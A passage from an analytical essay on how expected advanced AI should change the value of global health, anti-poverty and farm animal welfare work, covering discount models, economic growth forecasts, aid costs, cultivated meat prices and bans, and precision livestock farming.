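The two options are equally good when p is about 25 percent. The model favors the cash by assuming that one year's salary doubles a person's welfare for the rest of their life. If the effect lasted only a year, the benefit without superintelligence would be about 0.12, and saving the child would be better at any value of p. On the other hand, the model leaves out the possibility that AI kills everyone, including the child.

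*If you believe in short AI timelines and a positive outcome* applies the same idea to kidney donation. It argues that the years a donated kidney adds might keep the patient alive until AI can greatly extend human life, in which case the donation would produce "hundreds if not thousands of expected QALYs". A QALY, or quality-adjusted life-year, is a year in full health, so a 10 percent chance of living another 1,000 healthy years is worth 100 QALYs. By comparison, *Kidney donation is a reasonable choice for effective altruists* estimates that giving a kidney to a stranger adds about 14 QALYs, with a plausible range of 6 to 20.

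A commenter objected that saving someone now may not add a life in the long run, because the population will eventually reach the limit set by its resources or rules. A patient who lives for a thousand years then takes a place that somebody else would have had, so the donation adds roughly the ordinary years of life, not the extra thousand. Jeff Kaufman had made a similar argument about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them. A society able to revive them could use the same resources to create new people.

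If the aim is as many good years as possible, whoever lives them, this objection removes most of the gain. But Nardo's model counts benefits to particular people, and the child in Zambia doesn't benefit from someone else being born later. Common sense supports Nardo's view to some extent, since few people would excuse letting a child die because the parents could have another. Still, a donor who gives some weight to both views should multiply the value of saving a life by much less than the kidney argument suggests.

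### If the transition reaches poor countries late

OscarD's calculation counts no benefits after transformative AI arrives. St Jules replied that the poorest countries might not feel much effect for years afterwards. OscarD had pictured either a rapid collapse or economic growth of at least 20 percent a year, and agreed that St Jules's point weakened the conclusion. Another commenter thought the delay would make little difference unless some of the scientific problems proved very hard.

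*Should recent AI progress change the plans of people working on global health* led to a similar exchange. The post argued that anyone who expects AI to go well should be much less excited about deworming and other programmes that raise incomes over decades. A reader answered that AI would have to go well for poor people in poor countries in particular, and that the gains from industrialisation and computing had reached them slowly and unevenly. The post's writer still thought the Industrial Revolution had probably done more to reduce poverty in those countries than any health programme. The reader agreed that it had reduced poverty overall, but said this had taken a long time. Both can be right, because a benefit can be large and still arrive late, and other work is needed in the meantime.

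The reader added that the people who design income programmes already assume a fair amount of economic growth. If so, an AI boom 30 years from now would reduce the programme's estimated value by less than it first appears, because gains that far away already count for little in the estimate.

The survival curve can include a delay. Suppose a village feels nothing until ten years after AI transforms the rich world. At a 10 percent yearly risk, the curve then starts to fall only after the graduate's first five working years, and her career keeps 40 percent of its value instead of 16 percent, even if r is 0. That is almost as much as it would keep with no delay if 30 percent of the benefit survived the transition. The delay protects her work only from changes that have to spread, such as new medicines or economic growth. A catastrophe that killed everyone would reach the village without delay.

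### Dividing a budget between fast and slow projects

A funder, unlike the graduate, can pay for several kinds of work at once. Cook argued in 2022 for moving money from slow projects such as schooling to fast ones such as pain relief, and included a model for dividing the budget. In the model, fast projects help only in the year they happen. The model multiplies each year's benefits by the chance that AGI has not arrived, so AGI is the disruption and r is 0.

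In Cook's main example, the best fast project does five times as much good as the best slow one in the first year but only a quarter as much over the long run. If the slow project's benefit fades by 5 percent a year, the two are equally good when the risk of AGI is a constant 16 percent or so a year, which means a 50 percent chance of AGI within four years. A funder who thinks AGI is further away than that should put the first dollar into the slow project.

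The model assumes that each extra dollar spent on the same kind of work does less good than the one before, so even a funder who expects AGI to come late funds some pain relief once the best schools have enough money. When Cook changed the forecast from a 50% chance of AGI by 2040 to a 50% chance by 2030, the best plan shifted more money to projects whose benefits come sooner.

Cook also allowed for a 50 percent chance that funders would get a year's warning of AGI, in which case they would spend everything they had left on fast projects. That would require charities that could hand out a lot of pain relief at short notice, and Cook suggested that funders consider building that capacity in advance.

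## Would advanced AI end global poverty and disease?

What advanced AI would do for poor countries affects how fast a mosquito net or a career in public health loses its value. The best-known hopeful forecast is *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works 10 to 100 times as fast as people and can direct laboratories remotely. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" and asks what could happen in the five to ten years after it exists.

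Amodei thinks that major discoveries such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, made about once a year, drive more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people tend to make these discoveries, often years later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it for general gene editing. Amodei infers that biology lacks ideas more than experiments, so AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as fast. The next 50 to 100 years of progress would then take five to ten, and would include ways to prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases.

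He guesses that about half of these health benefits would reach even the poorest countries within the same five to ten years. Some new treatments would be easier to distribute than today's. Malaria patients now need drugs every time they catch the disease. A single-dose vaccine would need only one visit, and a gene drive could wipe out the mosquitoes without anyone treating patients.

Amodei describes a "dream scenario" in which poor countries' economies grow by 20 percent a year. Half of that growth would come from better economic decisions made with AI's help, and half from the spread of new technologies. He says this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where output is about $2,000 per person, to China's present level in five to ten years. Ten years at that rate would multiply output by 6.2, to about $12,400 per person, close to China's level. Five years would bring it only to about $5,000,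 and population growth would lower both figures.

He is much less confident about growth than about medicine, because corruption and weak institutions limit what intelligence can achieve. He also says that spreading the health benefits will take "a huge effort in global health, philanthropy, political advocacy". Someone who gives up malaria work because of his forecast is withdrawing some of the effort it depends on.

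Amodei has since emphasized distribution more. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that growth would come very easily but sharing wealth and protecting political freedom would not. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he warned that the economy could get stuck with extremely fast growth and extreme inequality.

### How AI could multiply the world's output

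Economists often describe an economy's output with the formula

Output = A × K^α × L^(1 − α)

Here K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, A is the level of technology, and α, often about one third, measures how much output depends on capital. If AI workers multiplied the workforce by eight and nothing else changed, output would rise fourfold, because the larger workforce would share the same capital. If they also multiplied capital by eight, output would rise eightfold. If some of them did research, A would rise as well.

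In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Davidson (2021) examined whether the world economy might grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100. For most of the past 10,000 years, extra output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Growth kept speeding up until families in richer countries began to have fewer children. AI could restart this process, because a company can spend extra income on chips to run more AI workers.

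Some people in the AI industry expect rapid economic growth soon. OODA Loop's *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* lists predictions of annual growth in advanced economies: 10 to 15 percent from Amodei, 30 percent or more from the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, and 100 percent in the 2030s from the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas.

The economist Chad Jones gives a reason for caution in a set of slides on AI and growth. He treats the tasks in an economy as complements, meaning each needs the others. If AI did nine tenths of the work instantly but the last tenth still took people as long as before, output could rise at most tenfold. But Jones finds that a growth explosion is possible in theory if AI does all the tasks in research.

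These models estimate how much the world would produce, not who would receive it. Korinek and Stiglitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, argue that automation could reverse the gains poor countries have made from joining the world economy. These countries mostly sell labour and raw materials, and machines that save on both reduce demand for them. Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future* finds a similar problem within the United States. In its fastest scenarios for 2030, society is far wealthier but many office workers have worse pay and job prospects. The American government could tax the winners to support the losers, but the government of Malawi can't tax a company in California that has put Malawian farmers or factory workers out of work.

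### From the laboratory to a treated child

Suppose AI designs a very good malaria vaccine. The table shows what has to happen before it protects a child in a poor district.

| Step | Where AI saves time | What still takes time |
|---|---|---|
| Design the vaccine | Reading papers, proposing ideas, designing molecules | Very little |
| Test it in cells and animals | Choosing and planning experiments | Cells and animals grow at their own speed |
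| Test it in people | Finding volunteers, analysing results | Waiting to see who falls ill |
| Get it approved | Preparing and checking documents | Rules that assume most new drugs fail |
| Make it and pay for it | Designing factories, planning supply | Construction, and finding a buyer |
| Bring it to the district | Predicting demand, planning routes | Nurses, roads, refrigerators and wages |
| Vaccinate the child | Reminding parents, answering questions | Parents who can reach the clinic and trust it |

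AI already helps most with the first step. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did in hours what would otherwise take weeks or months of reading, forming hypotheses and interpreting data. Robin also identified a candidate treatment for a leading cause of blindness.

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, surveyed 637 scientists about how AI had changed their work. On average, they said it saved them nearly seven hours a week. But about 44 percent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages such as physical experiments, according to *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026). About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter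 said it had shrunk. Among scientists who save time with AI, 46 percent spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output.

These are scientists' own impressions, and online panels may have included too many people who use AI often. A growing backlog also doesn't mean science is slowing down, since researchers could be testing more ideas than before while thinking of new ones even faster. Still, the answers fit the experience of people trying to automate laboratories. James Zou, who builds such systems at Stanford, told Hall that they mostly handle some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder to automate.

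How much the slow steps matter depends on whether AI can shorten them too. Suppose our vaccine would take 12 years today: two for design, one for tests in animals, seven for trials and approval, and two to reach the district. If AI makes only the design ten times faster, the total falls to 10.2 years. If trials and approval also shrink to one year combined, it falls to 4.2 years.

Amodei thinks a year is realistic for treatments that work very well. Many trials are slow because the drug barely works, so researchers need thousands of patients to detect the benefit. Regulators approved the COVID vaccines in nine months. He also expects companies to test many treatments at the same time, so slow trials would delay the first benefits but not reduce their number. Testing so many at once requires enough laboratories, volunteers and inspectors. But in June 2026 Amodei wrote that drugs typically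 take seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, and that AI would overload the system unless governments reformed it.

Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress. London, for example, has a housing shortage although people have known how to build houses for centuries. AI might still speed up the human part of a clinical trial. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of software that searches health records for suitable patients, which could make recruitment faster.

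The last steps in delivering health care vary most from country to country. A rich country with a good vaccine can usually get it to nearly everyone who wants it. In a poor district, a nurse can use AI to decide which villages to visit, but the nurse's wages still have to be paid. Health workers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo already use AI to write Ebola reports, and they need wages too.

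### Why have some countries stayed poor?

A country can get rid of malaria and remain poor. Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) considers three explanations for lasting poverty, which it calls lenses, and what AI would do about each.

AI helps most with problems caused by geography. Tropical countries suffer more from disease, heat and poor soil, and their average income fell from about 70 percent of that in temperate countries in 1820 to 25 percent in 1992. By Rethink Priorities' figures, neglected tropical diseases cause roughly 12 percent of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1 percent of research spending. AI could make research on them much cheaper, though companies will still prefer diseases whose treatments have paying customers unless someone gives them a reason to study the others. AI could also improve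 weather forecasts for farmers. In sub-Saharan Africa, forecasts sent by text message have raised harvests by as much as 66 percent.

Rethink Priorities doubts that such gains would make countries rich. The Kenyan payment service M-Pesa reduced poverty and helped families through bad times, but the evidence that it made the economy more productive is much weaker. This is a serious objection to Amodei's hopes for growth, but it matters less to someone who distributes bednets, because a child who survives has benefited even if the country's economy never catches up.

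AI can strengthen or weaken **institutions**. Governments that already work fairly well can use it to collect taxes, detect fraud and monitor land use, but those that mainly enrich their leaders can use it to watch their citizens, which may be cheaper than keeping them content with schools and clinics. AI also raises demand for minerals such as cobalt. The Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply but remains one of the poorest countries. In Myanmar, rare earth mining for Chinese chipmakers boomed after the 2021 coup and helped finance the military regime.

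Another danger would develop more slowly. Rulers have often accepted better education and government partly because they needed productive workers. If machines do the work, rulers no longer have that reason, and workers lose their bargaining power.

AI may do the most harm through trade. Poor countries have most reliably grown rich by moving farm workers into factories, selling cheap goods abroad and learning to make more valuable ones. Their factories tend to catch up with the most productive ones elsewhere, even where institutions are weak. But if AI makes production just as cheap in rich countries, companies have little reason to build factories in poor ones. AI can also already do much of the call centre work and simple programming that were expected to offer another route.

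Political leaders in developing countries are often more hopeful. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) reports that they expect AI to let their countries skip stages of technological development. Rethink Priorities thinks the optimistic case holds only if geography is the main obstacle, AI does not make institutions much worse, and factories remain a route to wealth or something replaces them. It considers partial gains in health and agriculture more likely, with most of the new wealth going to economies that are already productive.

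It cites the economist Daron Acemoglu's 2024 estimate that AI would raise productivity by about 1 percent over a decade. That figure now looks too low, and AI has improved so much since then that it is a poor guide to the 2030s. The argument about trade does not depend on the estimate, though, because more capable AI would threaten factory jobs more.

### What would superintelligence change?

Rethink Priorities leaves superintelligence out, although people who think other causes are obsolete usually have it in mind. Including it would change all three answers.

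Advanced AI would remove much of the effect that geography still has on poverty and disease. With capable robots, superintelligence could build roads, staff clinics and grow food in bad soil, so poor countries could use new inventions without first spending years training people. The last steps in the vaccine table would also become quick and cheap, provided someone sent the robots and the government let them in.

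Advanced AI would also completely end poor countries' ability to catch up through factory work, a problem Patel raised with Amodei in their interview. Poor countries have caught up in the past because they had many underused workers, and foreign companies brought the capital and knowledge to employ them. Patel argued that this stops working once labour is no longer scarce anywhere. Amodei replied that philanthropy should play some role, but that he would rather see growth that starts in the poor countries themselves. He suggested building data centres in Africa and making sure that some new AI-driven drug companies start in the developing world.

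This would help for a while, but data centres need few workers, and most of their profit goes to whoever owns the chips. Amodei tied the jobs at drug companies to a transition in which people still supervise the AI. After that transition, a country's income would depend on what it owned, what it could tax and what others chose to give it.

Superintelligence could make institutions much better or much worse, because it would give honest finance ministers and dictators alike far better advice than they have now. Amodei expects AI to improve health but sees no strong reason to expect it to advance democracy in the same way. Dickens thinks today's politics will not survive AGI, which suggests that neither the ministers nor the dictators would stay in power for long. If so, whether poor people share in the wealth depends on whoever or whatever replaces them.

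### Would ending extreme poverty be expensive?

The World Bank counts people as extremely poor if they live on less than $3 a day, or about $1,100 a year, adjusted for local prices. About 800 million people are below this line. The yearly cost of lifting all of them to it depends on how far below it they are. 80,000 Hours uses a rounded average income of $1,000 a year, which is close to the line, so the table also includes lower incomes. World income is roughly $120 trillion a year.

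| Average income of the extremely poor | Yearly cost of lifting them to the line | Share of world income |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 a year | $76 billion | 0.06% |
| $730 a year ($2 a day) | $292 billion | 0.24% |
| Nothing at all | $876 billion | 0.73% |

Even the last row, which is far too pessimistic, is less than 1 percent of world income. Prices are lower in poor countries, so donors would need fewer actual dollars than this, but they would also have to pay for delivery.

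The world could therefore afford to end extreme poverty without AI, but several things get in the way. Countries spend most of their money at home and use much of their aid for other purposes. Few extremely poor people have payslips, so nobody can top up each family's income by exactly the right amount. Paying all of them the full $1,100 would be simpler, but it would cost the amount in the last row. Some recipients live under governments or militias that would take a share. The transfers would close the gap for only a year, so donors would have to keep paying until recipients earned enough themselves.

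That support can disappear quickly. In 2025, the US government froze most foreign aid and then cancelled most programmes run by its aid agency, USAID. Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) defended such programmes and cited PEPFAR, the American HIV programme, as one of the efforts that have saved tens of millions of lives.

Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán's figure of 14 million deaths between 2025 and 2030 is about 2.3 million a year, nearly four times the number malaria kills. This is a projection, and the toll will be lower if the United States restores the funding or others replace it. But even if the toll is much smaller, people will have died of conditions doctors already knew how to treat.

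AI could still help with this problem by inventing treatments that depend less on donors. HIV patients need pills for life, so they are at risk whenever a budget is cut. A cure would need paying for only once. If AI produced a cure for HIV and a malaria vaccine that lasted a lifetime, future aid cuts would do less damage.

### Would much greater wealth be enough?

An optimist can accept all this and reply that AI will make the world so rich that even stingy donors will give enough. Rich countries now give a little under $200 billion a year in aid, about 0.17 percent of world income. The table shows how much the same share would provide after ten years at different growth rates.

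| World growth per year | World income after ten years | Aid at today's share |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | $161 trillion | $270 billion |
| 10% | $311 trillion | $520 billion |
| 30% | $1,650 trillion | $2,760 billion |

At 10 percent economic growth, aid could cover the middle estimate of the cost of ending extreme poverty, if all of it went to the extremely poor. At 30 percent, donors could cut the share of income they give by two thirds and still cover the highest estimate. This is the best reason to think AI could end extreme poverty without anyone becoming more generous.

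For transfers to end poverty, donors must not cut the share of income they give much further. Wealth alone doesn't guarantee this, since the United States cut aid in 2025 when it was richer than ever. Food and other necessities must also stay affordable. If demand from data centres and their owners raises the price of land and energy until necessities cost twice as much, the transfers would have to double.

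Aid would also fall short if the number of people who need help grew too much. Suppose automation left 3 billion people with no income. Paying each of them $1,100 a year would cost about $3.3 trillion, more than aid would provide even in the last row. The world could easily afford this, since it would be only 0.2 percent of world income in that row, but donors would have to give a larger share of their income than they do now.

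Private fortunes could fill part of the gap. Anthropic's cofounders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth (Fore 2026, *Anthropic’s billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*), and Amodei argues in his January 2026 essay that wealthy people have an obligation to help. But a $1 trillion fund earning 5 percent a year could pay out only $50 billion a year without shrinking, which is less than the lowest estimate of the cost. It could pay out much more if AI raised investment returns as well as the growth rate.

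Taxes could raise far more. Amodei writes that fast growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity, and suggests that governments might use it to fund a universal basic income. He is writing mainly about the United States, where people who lose their jobs can vote for such a policy, unlike a family in Burkina Faso. He also wants democracies to form a coalition that shares AI's benefits, partly by agreeing on common rules for approving medicines, and to put countries that stay outside it at a disadvantage. He told Patel that companies could still sell cures to authoritarian countries, though not data centres or chips. Poor people in those countries might then get the new medicines long before they got much of the new wealth.

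## Would advanced AI end factory farming?

People have usually eaten more meat as their countries have grown richer, so an AI boom that ended poverty could also increase the number of animals on farms. According to Masterson, who writes about AI and animals, factory farms hold more than 20 billion land animals at any time, and fish farms hold about 125 billion fish. Farmers also raise 440 billion shrimp a year.

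The usual hope is that AI will help companies make meat, eggs and milk without animals, and at a lower price than the ordinary products, so that nearly everyone switches and farms close. One method is cultivated meat, in which a company takes cells from a living animal, lets them multiply in a tank of nutrients called a bioreactor, and gives them a scaffold to grow on so that they form something like muscle. Another is fermentation, in which microbes or fungi produce the protein.

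### How much does cultivated meat cost?

The first cultivated burger, in 2013, cost €250,000 for 142 grams of meat. Friedrich (2026), in *Cultivated Meat Has Been Declared Dead. I Remain Optimistic*, reports that the Dutch company Mosa Meat has since cut its costs by a factor of 100,000. That works out to €2.50 a burger, or about €8 a pound. The ingredients for Wildtype's cultivated salmon cost less than $10 a pound. Zak Weston, an analyst who reviewed cost studies from five companies, thinks these companies could match or beat the cost of animal meat with their current cells and nutrients if they had commercial-scale factories.

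These figures come from companies that need investors, and were relayed by a longtime advocate of the technology. The cost of ingredients leaves out the factory and the staff, and Weston's conclusion is a projection. Percentages can also mislead. Upside Foods, which grows chicken, has cut its costs by 99.99 percent in under a decade, according to its founder. Friedrich guesses that an Upside nugget cost about $15,000 in 2016. If the company started from there, a nugget would still cost $1.50 to make, several times the supermarket price of an ordinary nugget.

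Chicken is especially hard to undercut on price. Masterson cites retail data in which plant-based meat cost about twice as much as beef, more than three times as much as pork and more than four times as much as chicken. So a new product could compete with beef while remaining far too expensive to replace chicken. Because one cow provides as much meat as more than a hundred chickens, shoppers who gave up beef would spare relatively few animals.

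Hardly anyone can buy cultivated meat yet. In late 2025, only a handful of restaurants in Washington, San Francisco and Singapore sold it (Daily News Hungary, *Good news or a step backwards?*). Upside launched its chicken in California restaurants a year later (Protein Report, *Upside Foods launches cell-cultured chicken in California restaurants*, 2026). Mark Post, who made the 2013 cultivated burger, told a panel that the technology is hard to scale up but companies could do it with enough funding and infrastructure (The Brussels Times, *Meat without slaughter*). The scientist Mozdziak expects cultivated meat to make the food supply safer eventually, but not any time soon (The Texas Tribune, 2025).

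### What could AI add?

AI's role so far seems to be mostly exploratory. Masterson expects it to help companies choose the cells that multiply best, find cheaper nutrients and predict how ingredients will behave before anyone makes them. AI is well suited to these searches because they have a clear measure of success.

How much this would help depends on what is holding the companies back. Wildtype's cofounder told Friedrich that the company already has the science and the recipe, and needs only time and capital to produce more. Friedrich adds that approvals have taken years and factories have been very hard to finance. If that is right, a better recipe would help mainly by attracting investors. But if the companies are underestimating their costs, there is still an important scientific problem for AI to solve.

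AI could also replace workers. Masterson argues that this would take away an advantage animal farming gets from low-paid labour. But it would also make animal products cheaper. Suppose conventional chicken costs $3 a pound, including $1 for labour, and cultivated chicken costs $6, including $1.50 for labour. If automation cut labour costs to zero, the prices would fall to $2 and $4.50. The gap would shrink from $3 to $2.50, but cultivated chicken would go from twice the price of conventional chicken to 2.25 times the price.

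### Would people switch?

Consumers say price is among their top three considerations when deciding whether to buy plant-based protein, according to Masterson. Taste, habit and suspicion could also matter a lot. FoodNavigator's *Cultivated meat* (2026) lists safety, consumer trust and compliance with halal rules among the remaining hurdles.

Surveys show more public tolerance of cultivated meat than the politics might suggest. Green Queen's *Hungarian Parliament Votes to Ban Cultivated Meat* reports that more than 60 percent of Hungarians oppose a ban, and about 55 percent support allowing sales if regulators find the meat safe. But people can support the sale of food they would never eat, so these figures are weak evidence of how many would give up ordinary meat.

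Milk offers better evidence because people have spent their own money. Plant-based milk made up 15 percent of US milk sales in 2023, up from around 6 percent a decade earlier, according to Fortune (2024). If it kept gaining nine percentage points a decade, it would reach half of sales in about 2062. But plant-based milk usually costs more than cow's milk, so a cheaper substitute might spread much faster. Meat substitutes have become less available in some places. In November 2026, for example, Starbucks dropped its sandwich made with Impossible's plant-based meat (Protein Report's *Ivy Farm wins UK approval for cell-cultured Wagyu pet food* (2026)).

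Clatterbuck and Muñoz Morán argued that even if AI invented very cheap cultivated meat, companies would probably need years to build the factories and compete with farms. A commenter suggested that it might take only a couple of years. AI could skip the slow improvement of production methods and speed up mining and construction. Investors would have a proven design to fund, and some would be much richer because of AI, so they could build many plants at once.

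People eat roughly 350 million tonnes of meat a year. Replacing all of it would take 35,000 production plants if each made 10,000 tonnes a year, which is an invented but fairly ambitious figure. Today's construction industry could not build that many in two years, but one with capable robots might.

Clatterbuck conceded the point about construction and called it a weak part of the case against AI solving factory farming. She thought the main question was whether social and legal barriers would stop people from switching. Those barriers could also keep the price high, since investors won't pay for thousands of plants if they expect few customers.

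The commenter had also suggested that people might become rich enough to pay for meat from well-treated animals, or to subsidise it for others. Clatterbuck was more pessimistic, because many affluent shoppers today could afford such meat but don't buy it. She was more open to the idea that low prices could change culture. If companies making meat alternatives somehow built huge capacity before the public accepted their products, those products might become far cheaper than meat, and the savings might change attitudes quite quickly. She said she was very uncertain about this.

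A few rich investors or one government could start that process by paying for the first plants without waiting for demand. It would probably work best for nuggets, sausages and ready meals, where shoppers pay little attention to the meat itself. Clatterbuck's doubts seem stronger for a roast chicken at a family celebration.

### How AI could make factory farming worse

Farmers can use AI too, through precision livestock farming, which uses sensors, cameras and microphones to monitor animals and automatically adjust their feed, air or medicine. According to Masterson, the market was worth $7.5 billion in 2024 and is forecast to reach almost $20 billion in 2033, which implies growth of about 11 percent a year.

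Some of this could help the animals. A sick pig often eats and moves less, so a computer that tracks its feeding could alert the farmer before the disease becomes painful or fatal. Sensors in fish farms can raise an alarm when ammonia builds up in the water. Cameras in slaughterhouses could spot animals that are still conscious after stunning, and the footage would let inspectors check whether a company obeys the law.

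But farmers buy monitoring equipment mainly to save money. Disease limits how many birds a shed can hold, so catching it early may let the farmer pack in more. Cheaper production also lowers prices and raises sales. Suppose monitoring reduced each chicken's suffering by 10 percent but made chicken cheap enough that people ate 15 percent more of it. Total suffering would rise by 3.5 percent, because 0.9 × 1.15 = 1.035. Lower prices would also make it harder for cultivated chicken to compete.

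Clatterbuck suggested that if AI would make farming worse through a particular technology, campaigns to ban that technology become more valuable. Vaintrob and West were sceptical of such campaigns after a very brief review. They expected new rules to take years, by which time AI might have changed farming anyway, and they found no specific project that looked promising. A campaign that could succeed quickly might still be worthwhile, such as persuading a supermarket not to buy from farms that use monitoring to crowd animals more tightly.

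AI could also make it practical to farm more species. Insects are a particular worry because a kilogram of food can require thousands of them. Harris (2025), in *Animal advocates should respond to transformative AI maybe arriving soon*, adds that farms might start using animals for purposes other than food, such as processing waste or making medicines. Cheaper meat substitutes would not prevent these uses.

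Advocates can act before an industry exists, as with octopus farming. The Spanish company Nueva Pescanova wants to raise a million octopuses a year in the Canary Islands, starting in 2027, but has not secured the necessary approvals. Masterson cites a survey of 14,131 adults in 13 EU countries and the United Kingdom, in which about half supported national bans on intensive octopus farming and fewer than one in five opposed them. California banned octopus farming in 2024. Such bans are relatively easy to pass because there are few octopus farmers to object.

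Governments might keep farms going after people stop wanting their products. Vaintrob and West point out that the US Department of Agriculture is instructed to buy surplus farm products, so raising animals can bring in money even without enough customers. They worry that AI could enforce similar rules long after people have stopped eating meat. They also mention that people might write well-intentioned agreements to protect "historical practices" without considering the effect on chickens. They think such rules are worth preventing but know of no concrete opportunity to do so.

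### Where is cultivated meat banned?

Eight American states have passed bans. The end dates come from Stone, Christopherson and Whitest, in *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation*.

| State | Year passed | Ban ends |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama and Florida | 2024 | No end date |
| Mississippi, Montana and Nebraska | 2025 | No end date |
| Indiana | 2025 | 30 June 2027 |
| Texas | 2025 | 1 September 2027 |
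| South Dakota | 2026 | 30 June 2031 |

A little over a fifth of Americans live in these states, so companies can still reach most of the country. Louisiana has also passed a ban, but it will take effect only if the Supreme Court rules that such bans are constitutional. In 2026, Mississippi, where people can be jailed for three months for selling cultivated meat, became the first state to ban cultivated dairy too, according to RFD-TV's *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States*.

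Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023, and Hungary's parliament voted 140 to 10 to do the same in November 2025 (Racz 2025, *Hungary bans cell-based meat*). The European Commission called the Hungarian ban unjustified because it could pre-empt the EU's safety review. At the time, only two companies had applied to sell cultivated meat for people to eat in the EU, and both were at least a year from the market.

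The farm lobby clearly had a part in the bans on lab-grown meat. Leaders of the cattlemen's associations in Florida and Alabama supported their states' bans, and the Texas beef industry supported the one there, according to News From The States. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, instead cited a "global elite" that he said wanted to force people to eat meat from a petri dish (Quartz's *Seven states have banned a product most people couldn't buy*). But some ranchers oppose the bans (Scott-Reid 2025, *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*), and some European farmers say they welcome the competition.

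Companies have challenged the bans in court, so far without much success. Upside argued that federal law on poultry inspection overrides Florida's ban, but a federal appeals court disagreed in March 2026. The court's opinion (Brasher, 2026) treated the ban like state bans on foie gras and horsemeat, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida’s Lab-Grown Meat Ban Survives Upside Foods’ Appeal* (2026). The court did not decide whether the ban unlawfully restricts trade between states. In November, Upside and Wildtype made a similar argument against the Texas ban before another appeals court, saying the ban protects the state's cattle industry from outside competition.

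### Would farm politics survive AGI?

Some animal advocates think these laws will remain after the scientific problem is solved. One, quoted by Dickens, sees no obvious way for AGI to weaken the farm lobby, and expects the lobby to fight harder once cultivated meat becomes a real threat. On this view, AI makes campaigning more valuable, because the technology would be ready and politics would be the only remaining obstacle.

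Harris argues that AI might make cultivated meat much cheaper than ordinary meat within a few years, but that a ban or a food scare could stop it from replacing ordinary meat. Groups that now campaign on diets or cages could therefore shift to winning acceptance for cultivated meat. Benjamin Hilton, whom Harris quotes, suggests making sure the meat satisfies religious dietary rules and preventing an EU-wide ban, which might last for decades.

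Dickens considers traditional advocacy sensible for people who expect AGI late or find it too unpredictable, and direct work on AGI sensible for people who hope to influence it. Dickens thinks the forecast that regulators will hold back cheap cultivated meat supports neither plan, and doubts that the politics of 2026 would survive AGI. Superintelligence might build machines that copy themselves, and Dickens writes that it would then be trivial to produce meat more cheaply than farms do.

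This is a good objection to plans for campaigning after AGI, but it is weaker against Harris, who thinks AI well short of AGI could make cultivated meat cheap. If that happened in 2030 and AGI arrived in 2036, today's parliaments and lobbies would have six years to keep the meat out of shops. If AGI came first, nobody could confidently say whether a ban in Texas would still matter.

Vaintrob and West expect some technology, perhaps one nobody has thought of yet, to outcompete farmed animals, much as tractors replaced oxen and the telegraph replaced messenger pigeons. They think people in a world transformed by AI would keep animals mainly out of sentiment, so any remaining suffering would more likely be among wild animals than on farms. They don't rule out that farming could survive because of nostalgia or new uses for animals.

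The comparison with oxen works where people care only about the result. A farmer who wanted a ploughed field had no reason to mind what pulled the plough. Many people who buy minced meat may likewise not mind how it is made, but some want meat from an animal that lived on a farm, which a machine can't produce. Tractors also took decades to replace most working animals, even in rich countries and without any bans to slow their spread.

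Vaintrob and West also think parts of American law are unusually likely to survive the transition, which is in tension with Dickens's claim that current politics would lose its influence. But Dickens endorses their advice to keep some attention on laws that could lock in bad treatment of animals. So even people who expect AI to end the farm lobby's power see some value in stopping the lobby from securing lasting laws before then.

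### What can reforms do in the meantime?

Reforms that take effect quickly are the safest choice, because they help animals for however long factory farming lasts. Harris gives the Shrimp Welfare Project's work on humane slaughter as an example, but warns that many corporate campaigns take three to five years to have any effect.

Harris is nevertheless less enthusiastic about pursuing quick results than about other responses to AI. A movement that pursued only quick results might be less likely to end factory farming before transformative AI arrives, and Harris thinks ending it would matter far more in the long run. That is a reason for some advocates to work on cultivated meat or lasting laws, but it doesn't reduce how much a quick reform would help animals.

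Suppose the graduate joins the group that campaigns for chickens, and helps persuade a supermarket chain to stop buying eggs from a million caged hens. If the chain switches at the start of 2029 and AI ends egg farming at the start of 2034, hens will have spent a combined five million years outside cages. A hen on an egg farm lives for about a year and a half, so more than 3 million birds will have had room to walk and spread their wings. If AI ends egg farming at the start of 2030 instead, the total will be one million years. If the campaign takes until 2034 to succeed, it will not have helped any hens.

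Ordinary politics can also end a reform early. In October 2026 a judge refused to dismiss the US government's challenge to a California law against selling eggs from hens kept in cruel conditions (Law360's *9th Circ. Invited To Take A Crack At Feds' Calif. Egg Law*). If the challenge succeeds, farmers could put new hens in cages, but the hens that have already lived cage-free will still have had better lives.

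## If AI turns out well for people, will animals benefit too?

AI could do everything people want and still leave animals as badly off as they are now. Most people eat meat and eggs from factory farms, and an AI that served their actual preferences would help them keep doing so. If a supermarket asked it how to sell cheaper eggs, it might work out how to keep more hens in each shed. The supermarket and its customers would be satisfied, and the engineers who trained the AI could say they had aligned it successfully.

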